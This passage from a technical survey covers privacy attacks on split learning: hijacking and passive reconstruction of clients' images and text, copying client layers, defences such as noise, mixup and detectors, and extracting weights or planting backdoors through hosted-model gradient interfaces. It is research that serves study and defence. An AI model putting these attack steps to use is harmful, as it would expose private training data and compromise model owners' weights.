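| Low average over the last 20 scores | 0% | 1% | 21% | 45% |
| Most groups of 5 scores have low averages | 0% | 0% | 2% | 11% |

*False alarms in honest training runs.*

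False alarms are more common on harder tasks because a network that has learned little responds to random labels much as it does to real ones. Waiting longer before deciding reduces false alarms but gives the attacker more time. The attacker got little more than noise under the fastest rule. The slowest rule took between 55% and 70% of the first pass through the data to detect the attack, although the rebuilt images from the two CIFAR datasets still lacked the originals' distinguishing features.

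A hijacking server can try to disguise its attack by mixing the honest loss into the forged one. This raised the attack's scores, but SplitGuard still detected it in every run. SplitGuard's more serious weakness, as Erdoğan and colleagues recognised, is that a server could notice the random labels and answer those batches with gradients from an honest model. They suggested changing only a few labels per batch. With 4 of 64 labels changed, a model that is 98% accurate on MNIST should still score about 92%, so the server would find the batch hard to pick out.

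*Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* (Fu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) presents SplitSpy, a hijacking attack in which the server keeps a second model that learns the real task and uses it to spot falsely labelled data. The paper reports that SplitSpy evades SplitGuard, and proposes a passive detector called the Gradients Scrutinizer. In honest training, two examples with the same label tend to produce more similar gradients than two with different labels. In a hijack there is no such difference. The client only has to compare the gradients it already receives, so there are no false labels for the server to notice.

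The Gradients Scrutinizer combines three measurements: how far apart the two sets of similarities are on average, how much they overlap, and how smoothly they change over time. *SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) criticizes this approach as fragile because the client has to choose so many settings. In the SplitOut method, the client first trains a simulated copy of the whole network on about 1% of its data and records the gradients. It then applies a standard outlier test, which checks whether a new gradient lies in a much sparser region than its neighbours do. If most of the recent gradients look like outliers, the client stops training. The paper reports that the method catches the known hijacking attacks, including one that can bypass SplitGuard, with almost no false alarms. The client needs enough computing power to train the whole network briefly and a reasonable idea of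 what the server's layers look like.

Detection only works against a server that behaves differently from an honest one. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) reports that the Gradients Scrutinizer easily detected the hijacking attack and prevented the reconstruction. The paper's own attack, FORA, rebuilt images almost as well as hijacking did in an unprotected system, without the drastic tampering that makes hijacking detectable.

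### Adding noise and hiding activations

Clients can also try to make their activations less revealing. An early defence adds a penalty to the client's loss for activations that correlate strongly with the inputs. Pasquini and colleagues found that the penalty stopped the hijack on MNIST only when it was so large that the model could barely learn its real task. Even then, the server could overcome the penalty by multiplying its own loss by 25.

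Gawron and Stubbings tested differential privacy, which is also the basis for the noise that Thapa and colleagues proposed. The client caps the size of its weight gradients and adds random noise before updating its layers. Lower values of a parameter called epsilon mean more noise and more privacy. On MNIST with epsilon at 10, the reconstructions were poor after 10,000 iterations but very accurate after 100,000. With epsilon at 0.5, they were still poor after 100,000 iterations, but the error was steadily falling. Gawron and Stubbings concluded that differential privacy can at most delay the attack.

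Differential privacy, used in this way, prevents a finished model from memorising individual records. It must still let the client's layers learn, so a hijacker can still train them towards its own goal. The SplitGuard paper points out that the delay could help a client that also runs a detector. Gawron and Stubbings had some success compressing CelebA images before training, which left the rebuilt faces unidentifiable. Compression discards information that the real task might need, though, and an attacker might still infer a person's attributes.

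*Secure Split Learning against Property Inference, Data Reconstruction, and Feature Space Hijacking* (Mao, Xin and colleagues, 2023) adds noise to the activations themselves, which directly limits what each one reveals. The method randomly sets some activations to zero and perturbs the rest before they leave the client. It treats returned gradients in a similar way to protect the other party. On CIFAR-100, protecting the client with epsilon at 4 reduced accuracy from 76.20% to 74.41%, and the stronger protection of epsilon at 1 reduced it to 65.32%.

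A cryptographic alternative hides the activations from any single server. *Make Split, not Hijack* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2024) uses function secret sharing, which divides a function into two parts. Neither part reveals the function, but their outputs add up to the function's output. The client adds a random mask to its activations and sends the result to two servers, which each compute their share of the remaining layers. The protection depends on the two servers not combining their information.

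Khan and colleagues' proof that the protocol is secure against hijacking assumes a semi-honest attacker, but a hijacker departs from the protocol by definition. They also argue that one server can't reconstruct the shared layers, but Pasquini and colleagues' attacker didn't need those layers and replaced them. Masking probably makes hijacking harder, because a single server can no longer see the activations it needs to train its discriminator. The proof doesn't cover a server that returns a false share of the gradient, and Khan and colleagues report no hijacking experiments.

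The protection also makes training much slower. On MNIST, ten passes through the data took between 161 and 220 minutes, compared with about 1.4 minutes for ordinary split learning, and accuracy fell from 99% to about 97%. Applying the same cryptography to the whole network took much longer, around 20 hours.

### Hijacking and hosted models

Hijacking works only if the victim updates its layers using the attacker's gradients. An interface to fixed weights doesn't apply gradients, so a researcher who can only send queries, read activations or request gradients can't hijack the model. The attack would also be a poor way to steal a company's weights, because it would overwrite them while pulling the model's layers towards a function the attacker already knows.

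Researchers would have more control if they could supply their own loss or gradients for fine-tuning. If the interface let them define a loss on the activations at some layer and then updated the layers before it, they would have the same control over those layers as a malicious split-learning server. They could use it to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger in the input sets off. Erdoğan and colleagues describe a hijacking attack that does this by training the attacker's encoder to represent inputs with the trigger differently from other inputs, and then training the victim's layers to match that encoder. If the fine-tuned copy serves only the researcher who made it, though, nobody else is exposed to the backdoor.

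The gradient-shrinking trick matters more for the secrecy of the weights. By sending tiny gradients and enlarging the replies, a researcher could collect many gradients from almost unchanged weights, even if the service updated its weights after every gradient. The trick doesn't reveal any weights on its own, but it removes an obstacle for someone who has a way of calculating weights from gradients.

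Training one set of weights on several users' data also puts that data at risk. A researcher who could steer the shared layers would still need to see other users' activations to decode them, and a hosted service has no reason to pass those on. The malicious-client attack needs only the attacker's own queries and gradients, since the shared weights carry information about everyone else's data. Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated this for small image classifiers with clearly separated classes, which are very different from a language model trained on many kinds of text. Malicious clients can also plant backdoors in a shared network by sending poisoned gradients, as *Zorro* notes. The owner can avoid both problems by giving each user a separate copy of whatever weights the training changes, much as NDIF keeps users' edits apart.

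In the remaining arrangement, the researcher trains some layers locally using gradients the host sends back. This is ordinary split learning with the researcher as the client, so a malicious host could attempt the full hijack. The target would be the researcher's data rather than the owner's weights, and those data might include medical records or unpublished test questions that the developer isn't supposed to see. The host would need auxiliary data resembling the researcher's, which a company with a large collection of text might well have.

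A researcher in this position couldn't easily use SplitOut, because it requires simulating the host's layers, which belong to a closed frontier model. SplitGuard and the Gradients Scrutinizer are more practical, since they rely on labels and returned gradients. Their published tests used image classifiers, so it is unclear how well either would work on text, where a single passage can contain hundreds of labels.

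## What can a server learn while following the protocol?

A passive server returns the correct gradients, so the client has nothing to detect. The server saves the activations it receives and analyses them separately to recover the client's inputs, labels or a working copy of the client's layers. Copying the layers is the closest of these to stealing a hosted model, although here the attacker is the server, and it lacks only the client's part of the network.

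### Guessing the input and the weights together

*UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) assumes a passive server that knows the architecture of the client's layers but not their weights. The server has no auxiliary data and can't run its own inputs through those layers.

For each activation, the server searches for an input and a set of weights that would together have produced it.

1. The server makes a copy of the client's layers with random weights and starts with a blank image as its guess at the input.
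2. It runs the guess through the copy and calculates the mean squared difference between the result and the client's activation.
3. It keeps the copy's weights fixed and adjusts the guessed input by gradient descent to reduce the difference.
4. It keeps the guessed input fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the same difference.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the two activations match as closely as they are going to.

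Adjusting the input and weights at the same time often gave poor results. When adjusting the input, the server also minimises the image's total variation, which is large when neighbouring pixels differ a lot. Most pictures are fairly smooth, so this steers the search away from images that look like static.

In the worked example, a server that receives 6 and starts with a random weight of 1.5 settles on an input of 4. The search stops there because 1.5 × 4 is exactly 6, although the real input was 2 and the real weight was 3. UnSplit can therefore succeed only if the architecture or the preference for smooth images rules out most of the wrong answers.

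### How well the copies work

Erdoğan and colleagues attacked small convolutional networks, whose first layers apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. They used five sets of ten images from each dataset and varied the number of layers on the client's side. Copied first layers can't classify anything alone, so the accuracies below presumably describe the copy joined to the server's own layers, which are the originals.

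| Client layers | MNIST (original 98%) | Fashion-MNIST (original 88%) | CIFAR-10 (original 71%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.45% | 86.11% | 58.03% |
| 2 | 95.69% | 84.34% | 54.02% |
| 3 | 93.75% | 81.24% | 55.15% |
| 4 | 76.27% | 66.17% | 43.69% |
| 5 | 65.27% | 11.54% | 46.75% |
| 6 | 63.3% | 16.12% | 18.54% |

*Accuracy of UnSplit's copies on test images.*

All three tasks have ten classes, so random guessing would score about 10%. The copies are good on the two easier datasets up to three layers and then get worse quickly. A server can evidently reconstruct the inputs more accurately even when its copy of the layers is less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the reconstruction error fell slightly between five and six layers, from 0.111 to 0.089, while the copy's accuracy dropped from 46.75% to 18.54%.

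Other researchers have had less success with UnSplit. Gao and Zhang (*PCAT*, 2023) ran it against a different network on MNIST, and the copy was 4.25 percentage points less accurate than the original with one client layer and 34.70 points less accurate with two. Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues (*Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection*, 2024) used UnSplit's own code but could not fully reproduce the published results. They rebuilt images well with one client layer, but the images were badly degraded with more. The one-layer results look fairly solid, but the results for two or three layers may depend on the network.

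### Labels behind a single layer

UnSplit also includes an attack on labels for when the client keeps only the last layer, or head, to hide the labels and leaves the rest to the server. The server makes a copy of the head with random weights, calculates the gradients each possible label would produce, and picks the label whose gradients are closest to those the client sent. Erdoğan and colleagues report perfect accuracy.

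A random copy is good enough because only the correct class has a negative score gradient, whatever the head's weights are. Suppose the head gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the first class is correct. With the usual classification loss, each score's gradient is the probability of its class, minus 1 if that class is correct, so the gradients are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The gradient for each weight in the head is one of these numbers multiplied by an activation that the server supplied.

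The attack needs the gradients from one example at a time and a head with only one layer. Its formula also compares gradients for the head's weights, but a client in the U-shaped form normally sends only the gradient with respect to the activations. That gradient also depends on the head's secret weights, so the comparison should be less reliable. In Gao and Zhang's test on MNIST with a two-layer head, UnSplit's label accuracy was 9.1%, no better than guessing.

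### Training a stand-in for the client

Gao and Zhang realised that the server's own layers are a good guide to the client's, because they have learned to work with the client's activations. In their attack, PCAT, the server attaches a "pseudo-client" to the front of its layers and trains it on a small labelled dataset for the same task. The server doesn't need to know the client's architecture, and it can copy the client's function without using the client's activations.

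The server could do this after training, but the attack works better during training. Whenever the client sends a batch, the server picks its own examples with the same labels and runs them through the pseudo-client and then through the server's layers. It uses the resulting gradients to update only the pseudo-client. The server's layers learn from the client's batch alone, and the client receives the normal gradients. The pseudo-client thus adapts to the server's layers as they train, instead of having to fit the finished version.

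| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's examples per class | 5 | 250 | 10 |
| Network trained on those examples alone | 63.38% | 74.16% | 13.62% |
| Pseudo-client trained afterwards | 91.67% | 85.62% | 69.8% |
| Pseudo-client trained alongside | 96.89% | 89.48% | 73.46% |

*Test accuracy with two client layers.*

The original networks scored about 99% on MNIST and 93.2% on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, ten examples per class are enough to replace the network's first two layers when the rest is already in place, though far too few to train the whole network. With four client layers on that dataset, the copy was about ten points less accurate than the original. Gao and Zhang's networks group several operations into a layer, so these depths don't correspond exactly to UnSplit's.

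The server can also use the pseudo-client to rebuild the client's images. It trains a second network to turn the pseudo-client's activations back into inputs, applies that network to the real client's activations, and then refines the results. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* criticizes PCAT for relying on some of the client's private data. In the tests in the table, the server's examples did come from the client's training set, although Gao and Zhang also considered the case where the two sets don't overlap.

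### A stand-in that behaves like the client

A pseudo-client can do well at the task without producing the same activations as the real client. Zhu, Luo and colleagues found this in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) when they built a simple attack much like PCAT, using auxiliary data that didn't overlap with the client's. Their pseudo-client, which they call a simulator, reached a training loss similarly low to that of the client's layers, and a decoder learned to turn the simulator's activations back into images. But the decoder failed on the client's activations because the simulator had overfitted to the auxiliary data.

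Their attack, SDAR, adds two discriminators. The first learns to distinguish the simulator's activations from the client's, and the simulator trains to fool it while still learning the task. The second learns to distinguish images decoded from the client's activations from real auxiliary images, and the decoder trains to fool it. This resembles the feature-space hijack, except that the server changes its own simulator instead of manipulating the client's layers.

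The hardest of the main tests split ResNet-20, a standard image classifier, after the seventh of its nine building blocks. The client held 15 of the 20 layers and about 125,000 weights. With pixel values between 0 and 1, SDAR rebuilt CIFAR-10 images with a mean squared error of 0.0212, compared with 0.0568 for PCAT. UnSplit's images were unrecognisable at every split depth tested. SDAR's error rose only to 0.0258 when the server didn't know the client's architecture, and to 0.0297 when it had one-twentieth as many auxiliary images as the client had private ones. In the U-shaped form, the server also trained a simulator of the client's last layers and inferred about 98% of the labels correctly.

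Most of the improvement came from making the simulator's activations resemble the client's. The error rose to 0.0579, about the same as PCAT's, without the first discriminator, and was 0.0234 without the second. SDAR was also practical to run. At this depth, each training step took about 0.17 seconds with SDAR and nearly two hours with UnSplit, which has to solve a new search problem for every batch.

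Zhu and colleagues found that wide layers leak more than narrow ones, because they send more numbers about each input. They argue that earlier attacks looked stronger than they were because researchers tested them on unusually wide networks with shallow cuts. SDAR is also limited, because the server needs labelled auxiliary data and can't use classes that are missing from the client's task.

FORA, the attack in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, needs neither labels nor the server's layers. It trains a substitute client to produce activations like the real client's, using a discriminator and a second measure of how far apart the two sets of activations are after kernel functions map them into a shared space. The server then trains a decoder on the substitute's activations and applies it to the real client's activations, saved from the last round of training. The auxiliary images came from different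 datasets than the private images. The attack on CIFAR-10 used CINIC-10 with the duplicates removed, and the attack on CelebA used FFHQ faces.

FORA's results depend heavily on where the network is cut. On CIFAR-10, the structural similarity between original and rebuilt images (1 for identical images) was 0.926 with the cut after one layer, 0.622 after three and 0.030 after four. On CelebA with a two-layer client, it was 0.777 when the auxiliary data were faces from CelebA itself and 0.476 when they were faces from FFHQ, so an attacker who has to collect faces elsewhere loses a good deal of detail.

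### The distance-correlation defence

The early defence that penalises activations for correlating with the inputs uses distance correlation, a number between 0 and 1 that is high when inputs that are far apart also have activations that are far apart. A factor sets how much this number counts in the loss.

Erdoğan and colleagues tested UnSplit against this defence with three client layers. At the stronger of two settings, the protected network scored 96.34% on MNIST and the copy scored 96.35%. On Fashion-MNIST, the scores were 82.28% and 82.65%. At the weaker setting, the MNIST copy scored 98.50%, higher than both the network it was copying (97.42%) and the three-layer copy made without any defence (93.75%). Erdoğan and colleagues attribute the small differences between copies and originals to chance. The defence didn't prevent copying, and the scores suggest that a copy's score can vary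 by several points between runs.

The penalty makes it harder to reconstruct an image from its activation, but the server still has access to its own layers, which learn to work with whatever the client produces. PCAT uses those layers to copy the client, and Gao and Zhang report that the defence had little effect on the attack.

The defence reduces the quality of rebuilt images. In Zhu and colleagues' test on CIFAR-100, a medium setting nearly doubled SDAR's error, from 0.0220 to 0.0414, while training accuracy fell from 96.32% to 94.31%. Doubling that setting added almost no further protection and reduced training accuracy to 74.57%. Against FORA, the strongest setting reduced test accuracy by 1.5 points and lowered structural similarity from 0.830 to 0.563, leaving images that had lost colour but kept their outlines.

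### Many inputs and weights fit the same activations

Semenov and colleagues argue that in some networks, a passive server can't recover the inputs unless it already knows something about the data. Suppose the client's only layer takes two inputs and has weights of 4 and 1. For the input (1, 2), the activation is 1 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 6. The input (−2, 1) with weights of −1 and 4 also gives 6, because rotating the input and the weights by the same 90 degrees doesn't change the result.

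Watching the training doesn't help the server tell the two clients apart. If the server returns a gradient of −2 and the step size is 0.01, the first client's weights become 4.02 and 1.04 and the second client's become −1.04 and 4.02. When each client next processes its same record, both send 6.10.

This is true of any rotation or reflection in any number of dimensions. Let *X* be a table with one private record per row, *W* the client's weights and *H* = *XW* the activations. An orthogonal matrix *U* represents a rotation or reflection, and its transpose *U*ᵀ reverses it. A client with data *XU* and weights *U*ᵀ*W* therefore sends (*XU*)(*U*ᵀ*W*) = *XW*. If *G* is the returned gradient and γ is the step size, gradient descent changes the first client's weights to *W* − γ*X*ᵀ*G*. It changes the second client's to *U*ᵀ*W* − γ(*XU*)ᵀ*G*, which equals *U*ᵀ(*W* − γ*X*ᵀ*G*). The second client's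 weights are still *U*ᵀ times the first's, so the two clients send identical activations throughout training.

The wrong answer from the one-weight example, 4 × 1.5, is easier to rule out. After one step, the real client would send 2 × 3.04 = 6.08 for the same record, while a client with an input of 4 would send 4 × 1.58 = 6.32. A server that knew the step size and recognised the record could tell the two clients apart. It couldn't rule out an input of −2 with a weight of −3, because reversing both signs is a reflection. UnSplit doesn't compare successive steps in this way.

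The argument extends to a malicious server that knows the client's initial weights. If the client applies a fixed rotation before its first layer, the server can't undo the rotation without some knowledge of the data. Both results cover one linear layer trained by plain gradient descent. With Adam, a common training method that scales each weight's steps separately, rotating the data changes the activations. For that case, Semenov and colleagues prove the weaker result that training still reaches the same loss under certain conditions.

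Convolutional layers lack this protection. They reuse a small grid of weights across the image, and rotating the weights would break that pattern, so a server that knows the architecture can rule out rotated weights. Semenov and colleagues suspected that this was why UnSplit and hijacking had worked on images. They applied the "simple transformation" in their title, replacing the client's convolutional layer with a fully connected one, and ran UnSplit again. On MNIST, the server matched the activations almost perfectly, with an error of 0.00000003 compared with 0.02 for the convolutional client, but the images it rebuilt were much worse. The model's accuracy fell by 0.26 points on MNIST and 4.32 on CIFAR-10, where they used a different network.

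The proof assumes the server knows nothing about the data, but real attackers usually know something. If the server knows the inputs are handwritten digits, for example, it could rule out most rotations because they would produce patterns that look nothing like digits. Semenov and colleagues found that hijacking also failed against fully connected clients, even when the server had suitable auxiliary images, because the forged gradients pushed the activations for all the classes towards those of a few. They tested only one way of using auxiliary data, and a better one might work. They also caution that their approach may not help with language models, whose inputs are separate tokens instead of continuous values. Text does turn out to be easier to recover.

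An attacker who has inputs paired with their activations can get around the problem, because the pairs reveal how the client's layers transform an input, including any rotation. *What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) describes FIA-Flow, an attack on split inference that relies on such pairs. The attacker doesn't know the client's architecture or weights, but can run up to 4,096 images through the client's layers. A server in ordinary split learning can't do this, though someone with the same app or device as the victim perhaps could.

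FIA-Flow first trains a network to translate activations into the compressed code of an existing image generator. A second network corrects the code in a single step, and the generator turns it into a picture. Ren and colleagues checked whether a standard classifier put the rebuilt picture in the same category as the original. It did so for 71.3% of pictures rebuilt from activations in an early part of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-20, and for 36.8% of those rebuilt from activations near the end. An image generator can also add convincing details that were never in the original, so even a sharp picture may be inaccurate. The attack also worked on transformers, which contain many fully connected layers.

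### What a researcher gains from knowing the inputs

A researcher querying a hosted model has the input-output pairs that UnSplit's server lacks. In the example with two inputs, sending (1, 0) returns 4 and sending (0, 1) returns 1, which are the layer's weights. For any single linear layer, the researcher can solve for the weights with ordinary algebra after querying as many independent inputs as the layer has input values. The rotations that protect a split-learning client don't protect the hosted model, because the researcher knows the input's orientation.

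UnSplit gives a rough measure of how much choosing the inputs helps. An older attack, in which the attacker could send its own images through the client's layers, needed only 12 queries to match UnSplit's reconstructions on MNIST when the client had one layer, and 70 when it had four. Those figures are for reconstructing images, but choosing the inputs should help in the same way with copying weights.

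Most of the image results don't concern weights. The reconstruction errors for SDAR, FORA and FIA-Flow measure how well an attacker recovers inputs, and the label attacks recover labels, both of which the researcher already knows. UnSplit's and PCAT's copy accuracies are relevant to the theft of layers, but they measure how well the copies perform a task, not whether their weights match the client's. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* also compared the activations of each copy with the client's on CIFAR-10, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. With two client layers, UnSplit scored 0.200, PCAT 0.592 and FORA 0.810, so even the best copy only approximated the client's layers.

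PCAT also depends on the server holding the rest of the network. A researcher could imitate part of the attack through an interface that accepts activations at a chosen layer and returns gradients at that layer. They could train replacements for the earlier layers on their own data while the later layers stayed on the owner's machines. The replacements would still need those later layers to produce an answer.

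A researcher who wants the whole model faces many more withheld layers. UnSplit's copies deteriorated beyond three withheld layers, but its server was also guessing the inputs, so the same limit may not apply to someone who knows them. The size of the search is a more general obstacle. SDAR's stand-in replaced about 125,000 weights, while large language models have billions. Semenov and colleagues consider UnSplit's alternating search to require too much computation to run efficiently on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. An interface that returned every layer's activations would let the researcher avoid much of that search by comparing each layer's inputs with its outputs.

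## How much text leaks from a split language model?

Text is easier to recover exactly than an image because each token comes from a fixed list. An attacker who holds a copy of the client's layers can check each guess by running it through them. In tests on GPT-2, a small language model, attackers recovered more than 90% of tokens from the activations alone.

### Testing one token at a time

Suppose a language has three tokens, a, b and c, which a model represents by the numbers 1, 2 and 4. The client's layer multiplies each token's number by 3 and adds the number of the token before it. For the text "b a", the client sends 6 for the first position and 3 × 1 + 2 = 5 for the second. An attacker who knows the layer tries each token in the first position and gets 3, 6 and 12. The client sent 6, so the first token is b. Given that b comes first, the three tokens would produce 5, 8 and 14 in the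 second position. The client sent 5, so the second token is a.

The attacker can recover the text one token at a time because most current language models are causal: the activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. With two positions and a list of three tokens, there are nine possible texts, but the attacker needs at most six tests. With 32 positions and a list of 50,000 tokens, roughly the size of GPT-2's, the attacker needs at most 1.6 million tests, while the number of possible texts has 151 digits.

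Small errors also matter less when the attacker is rebuilding text. If noise turned the first activation from 6 into 6.4, an attacker rebuilding a pixel would divide by 3 and get 2.13 instead of 2, but for an attacker rebuilding text, the nearest candidate would still be 6, which gives exactly b.

The method fails if two texts produce the same activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that this almost never happens in standard causal transformers. With a single weight *w*, the tokens 2 and 4 produce activations of 2*w* and 4*w*, which are equal only if *w* is 0. The proof extends this idea to whole texts and all of a model's weights. The weights that give two different texts the same activations form a set with zero volume. Randomly chosen starting weights have zero probability of falling in that set, and gradient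 descent doesn't move them into it.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions. Coarse rounding could still cause collisions, as could giving two tokens the same starting vector.

Their algorithm, SipIt, recovers a text from left to right as in the example. It needs the activations for every position at one layer and the weights of the layers up to that point. It can test candidates in random order or compute gradients itself to try likely ones first. Nikolaou and colleagues mention that an attacker might get the activations through, for example, an interface that exposes them. Each set of activations matches only one text, so the remaining difficulty is finding that text efficiently, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out for GPT-2.

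### Attacks on fine-tuning

A server that helps a client fine-tune a language model doesn't know the client's exact weights, because they change during training. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024) argued in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks for Large Language Models* that the original weights are close enough for an attack, because fine-tuning changes a trained model so little that the features the attack relies on stay largely the same. They call this the "not-too-far" property.

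The BiSR attack applies to the U-shaped form of split learning. In one example, the client holds the first two and last two of the model's 32 blocks of layers, and the server holds the 28 in between. The server attacks in two stages while following the protocol.

1. It runs other text through its copy of the original first layers and trains a network to turn the resulting activations back into text. Applied to the client's activations, this network produces a first guess.
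2. It adjusts the guess until it would produce both the activations and the gradients that the client sent.

The gradients help because they depend on the labels, which in fine-tuning are the text itself, shifted by one position. Older attacks that used only gradients often had trouble putting the tokens in order. BiSR avoids this problem because it also uses activations, each of which belongs to a known position.

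*Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, by a separate group (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reports tests of BiSR on four models with 3 to 14 billion weights. The private texts were banking requests, questions to a virtual assistant and conversations about mental health. The group scored each reconstruction with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Without a defence, BiSR scored between 0.948 and 1.000 on every combination of model and dataset.

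These scores slightly overstate the attack's success for two reasons. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so a score of 1 doesn't guarantee an exact copy. Jin and colleagues also assumed that the server knows the client's current weights at every step, a stronger assumption than Chen and colleagues made. It is plausible in split federated learning, where clients regularly upload their layers for averaging.

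The server can recover some of the text without a special attack. It runs the client's activations through its own copy of the remaining layers and reads off the predicted next tokens, a method Jin and colleagues call Direct Forward. This scored 0.65 to 0.71 on the mental health conversations but at most 0.13 on the two collections of short requests. The scores on the conversations rose during fine-tuning because training makes the model better at predicting the client's text.

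### What the gradients add

BiSR combines activations and gradients, so you can't tell from its scores how much each contributes. Politis and Pappas separated the two in an October 2026 preprint, *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*. They split GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 124 million weights, after the third or sixth layer. The client trained on 128 passages of 32 tokens each from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the attacker had to rebuild 256 others.

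The attacker only watches the traffic. It holds 32 public passages and a copy of the client's layers, either the version anyone can download or the client's own version after training. It never has the server's layers. The attack has four steps.

1. The attacker runs the public passages through its copy of the client's layers. It then fits a linear map from each activation to the embedding of its token, the vector that represents the token when it enters the model.
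2. It applies the map to an activation from a private passage and lists the 32 tokens with the closest embeddings.
3. If it can see gradients, it replaces half of this list with tokens that the gradients suggest.
4. It builds the passage from left to right. At each position it adds every candidate token to its two best partial texts, runs the results through its copy of the client's layers, and keeps the two whose activations best match the ones it observed.

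The gradient at each position contains information about the next token, because that token is the label. No position predicts the first token of a passage, so the gradients can't help recover it. An attack that used only gradients recovered 24% of tokens when the model was split after three layers and 50% when it was split after six. The signal is probably clearer at the later split because it has passed back through fewer of the server's layers.

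When the model was split after the sixth layer, an attacker with the public copy of the client's layers recovered 94.20% of tokens from activations alone and 97.38% when it also had gradients. The gain, calculated from unrounded figures, was 3.17 percentage points (95% interval 2.72 to 3.64). It disappeared when Politis and Pappas gave the attacker gradients from a different passage or filled half of the list with random tokens, so the improvement came from information in the right gradients.

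The share of passages that the attacker rebuilt with every token correct rose much more, from 13.71% to 37.77%.

| Cut after layer | Attacker's copy | Tokens, activations only | Tokens, with gradients | Whole passages, activations only | Whole passages, with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Public | 97.39% | 98.29% | 43.13% | 55.51% |
| 3 | Trained | 97.81% | 98.72% | 51.41% | 66.13% |
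| 6 | Public | 94.20% | 97.38% | 13.71% | 37.77% |
| 6 | Trained | 94.81% | 98.27% | 20.23% | 58.55% |

*Text recovered from GPT-2 without a defence.*

The public copy works almost as well as the trained one, which supports Chen and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning doesn't move the weights far. But the client in this experiment trained on only 128 short passages, so the weights had little chance to move.

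Politis and Pappas also ran their own version of SipIt, with a limit of 128 steps per token. With the cut after the sixth layer, it recovered 95.2% of tokens using the public copy and 98.1% using the trained one. SipIt's guarantee of exact recovery doesn't apply when the search has a limit or when the attacker's weights differ from the client's.

### Counting tokens and counting passages

A passage counts as rebuilt only if all 32 tokens are right. At 94.20% accuracy, the attacker makes an average of about 1.9 mistakes per passage (32 × 0.058). At 97.38%, it makes about 0.8, and many passages that had one or two mistakes now have none.

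If every token had the same independent chance of being right, the share of perfectly recovered passages would be 0.9420³² = 14.8% without gradients and 0.9738³² = 42.8% with them. The real figures are somewhat lower because the mistakes aren't spread evenly. The attacker got the first token wrong in 47% of passages without gradients and in 46% with them. Those errors alone kept whole-passage recovery below about 54%.

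Treating the first token separately gives a better estimate. Without gradients, the other 31 tokens each have an error rate of about 4.5%, so the expected share of perfect passages is 0.53 × 0.955³¹, or about 13%. With gradients, their error rate falls by nearly three-quarters, to about 1.2%, and the expected share is 0.54 × 0.988³¹, or about 37%. Both estimates are close to what Politis and Pappas measured.

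The count of perfect passages also understates how much a reader would learn from the reconstructed text. In about a third of the passages with a wrong first token, the attacker's token differed from the real one only by a leading space, which a reader wouldn't notice. Even a passage with two wrong words out of 32 usually reveals its subject. The token score can overstate how much a reader would learn, because it counts a comma as much as a patient's name.

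Politis and Pappas therefore also measured how often the attacker recovered specific names and numbers. Without a defence, it recovered at least 97.6% of numbers and between 67% and 97% of names, depending on the attack, where the model was split and the copy of the layers used.

### Mixing in decoys

How effective "secret mixup" appears depends heavily on the choice of score. In this defence, the client sends a blend of 75% true activation and 25% decoy, where the decoy is a real activation from earlier in training. In the three-token example, blending the activation 6 with a decoy of 12 gives 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 12 = 7.5. The nearest candidate is still 6, so the attacker still finds b.

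Under this defence, the attacker rebuilt at most 1.48% of passages exactly on GPT-2 but still recovered 83% to 91% of tokens. With the cut after the sixth layer and the public copy, the attack that used activations alone recovered 86.4% of tokens but rebuilt only 0.04% of passages exactly. It made more than four mistakes per passage on average, so almost no passage was copied exactly, but most of the text was still readable.

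Even with the defence, the attacker recovered 48% to 66% of names and 94% to 96.5% of numbers, so a client hiding account numbers or test results would get very little protection. Mixup also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts new text, by 27% to 32%. Politis and Pappas attacked it with the same methods they had used on the unprotected model, and an attacker who designed a method around the decoys would recover at least as much.

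An earlier design kept decoys separate from real activations, and its gradients revealed which vectors were decoys. *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (Politis and Pappas, September 2026) describes the problem. In this design, the client sends the cloud server batches of 80 vectors, 32 from real text and 48 decoys. The server runs its layers and returns the results. The client then computes the loss and sends back gradients so the server can train.

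The loss doesn't depend on the decoys, so its gradient with respect to each decoy is exactly zero. A server can therefore separate the real vectors from the decoys by looking for zero gradients. This worked on all 4,096 batches in each of nine training runs. The system had passed its privacy evaluation, which tested the activations but not the gradients.

Finding the real vectors didn't let the server read them, because the client had also compressed and rotated its activations and added noise to them. The best simple attack was only 0.65 to 1.50 percentage points more accurate at identifying tokens than always guessing the most common one, which is right 5% to 6% of the time. Politis and Pappas hid the zero gradients by limiting the size of each gradient and adding noise, with almost no loss of model quality. Secret mixup avoids zero gradients by including some real text in every vector.

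### Adding noise and rounding

Adding noise to the gradients does little to protect text that the activations already reveal. In the GPT-2 experiment, the attacker recovered 94.20% of tokens from activations alone, so it would get that much even if the gradients were useless. When Politis and Pappas added noise as large as the gradients themselves, the attacker still recovered 96.83%. When they rounded the gradients to four bits, which allows at most 16 values, it recovered 96.38%. These tests changed only what the attacker saw, so they don't measure how much the noise or rounding would harm training.

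Rounding the activations as well can hide the text, but in a second GPT-2 experiment it did so only when it also ruined the model. The attacker used only the linear map, without testing candidates. Politis and Pappas compared the attack's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common token.

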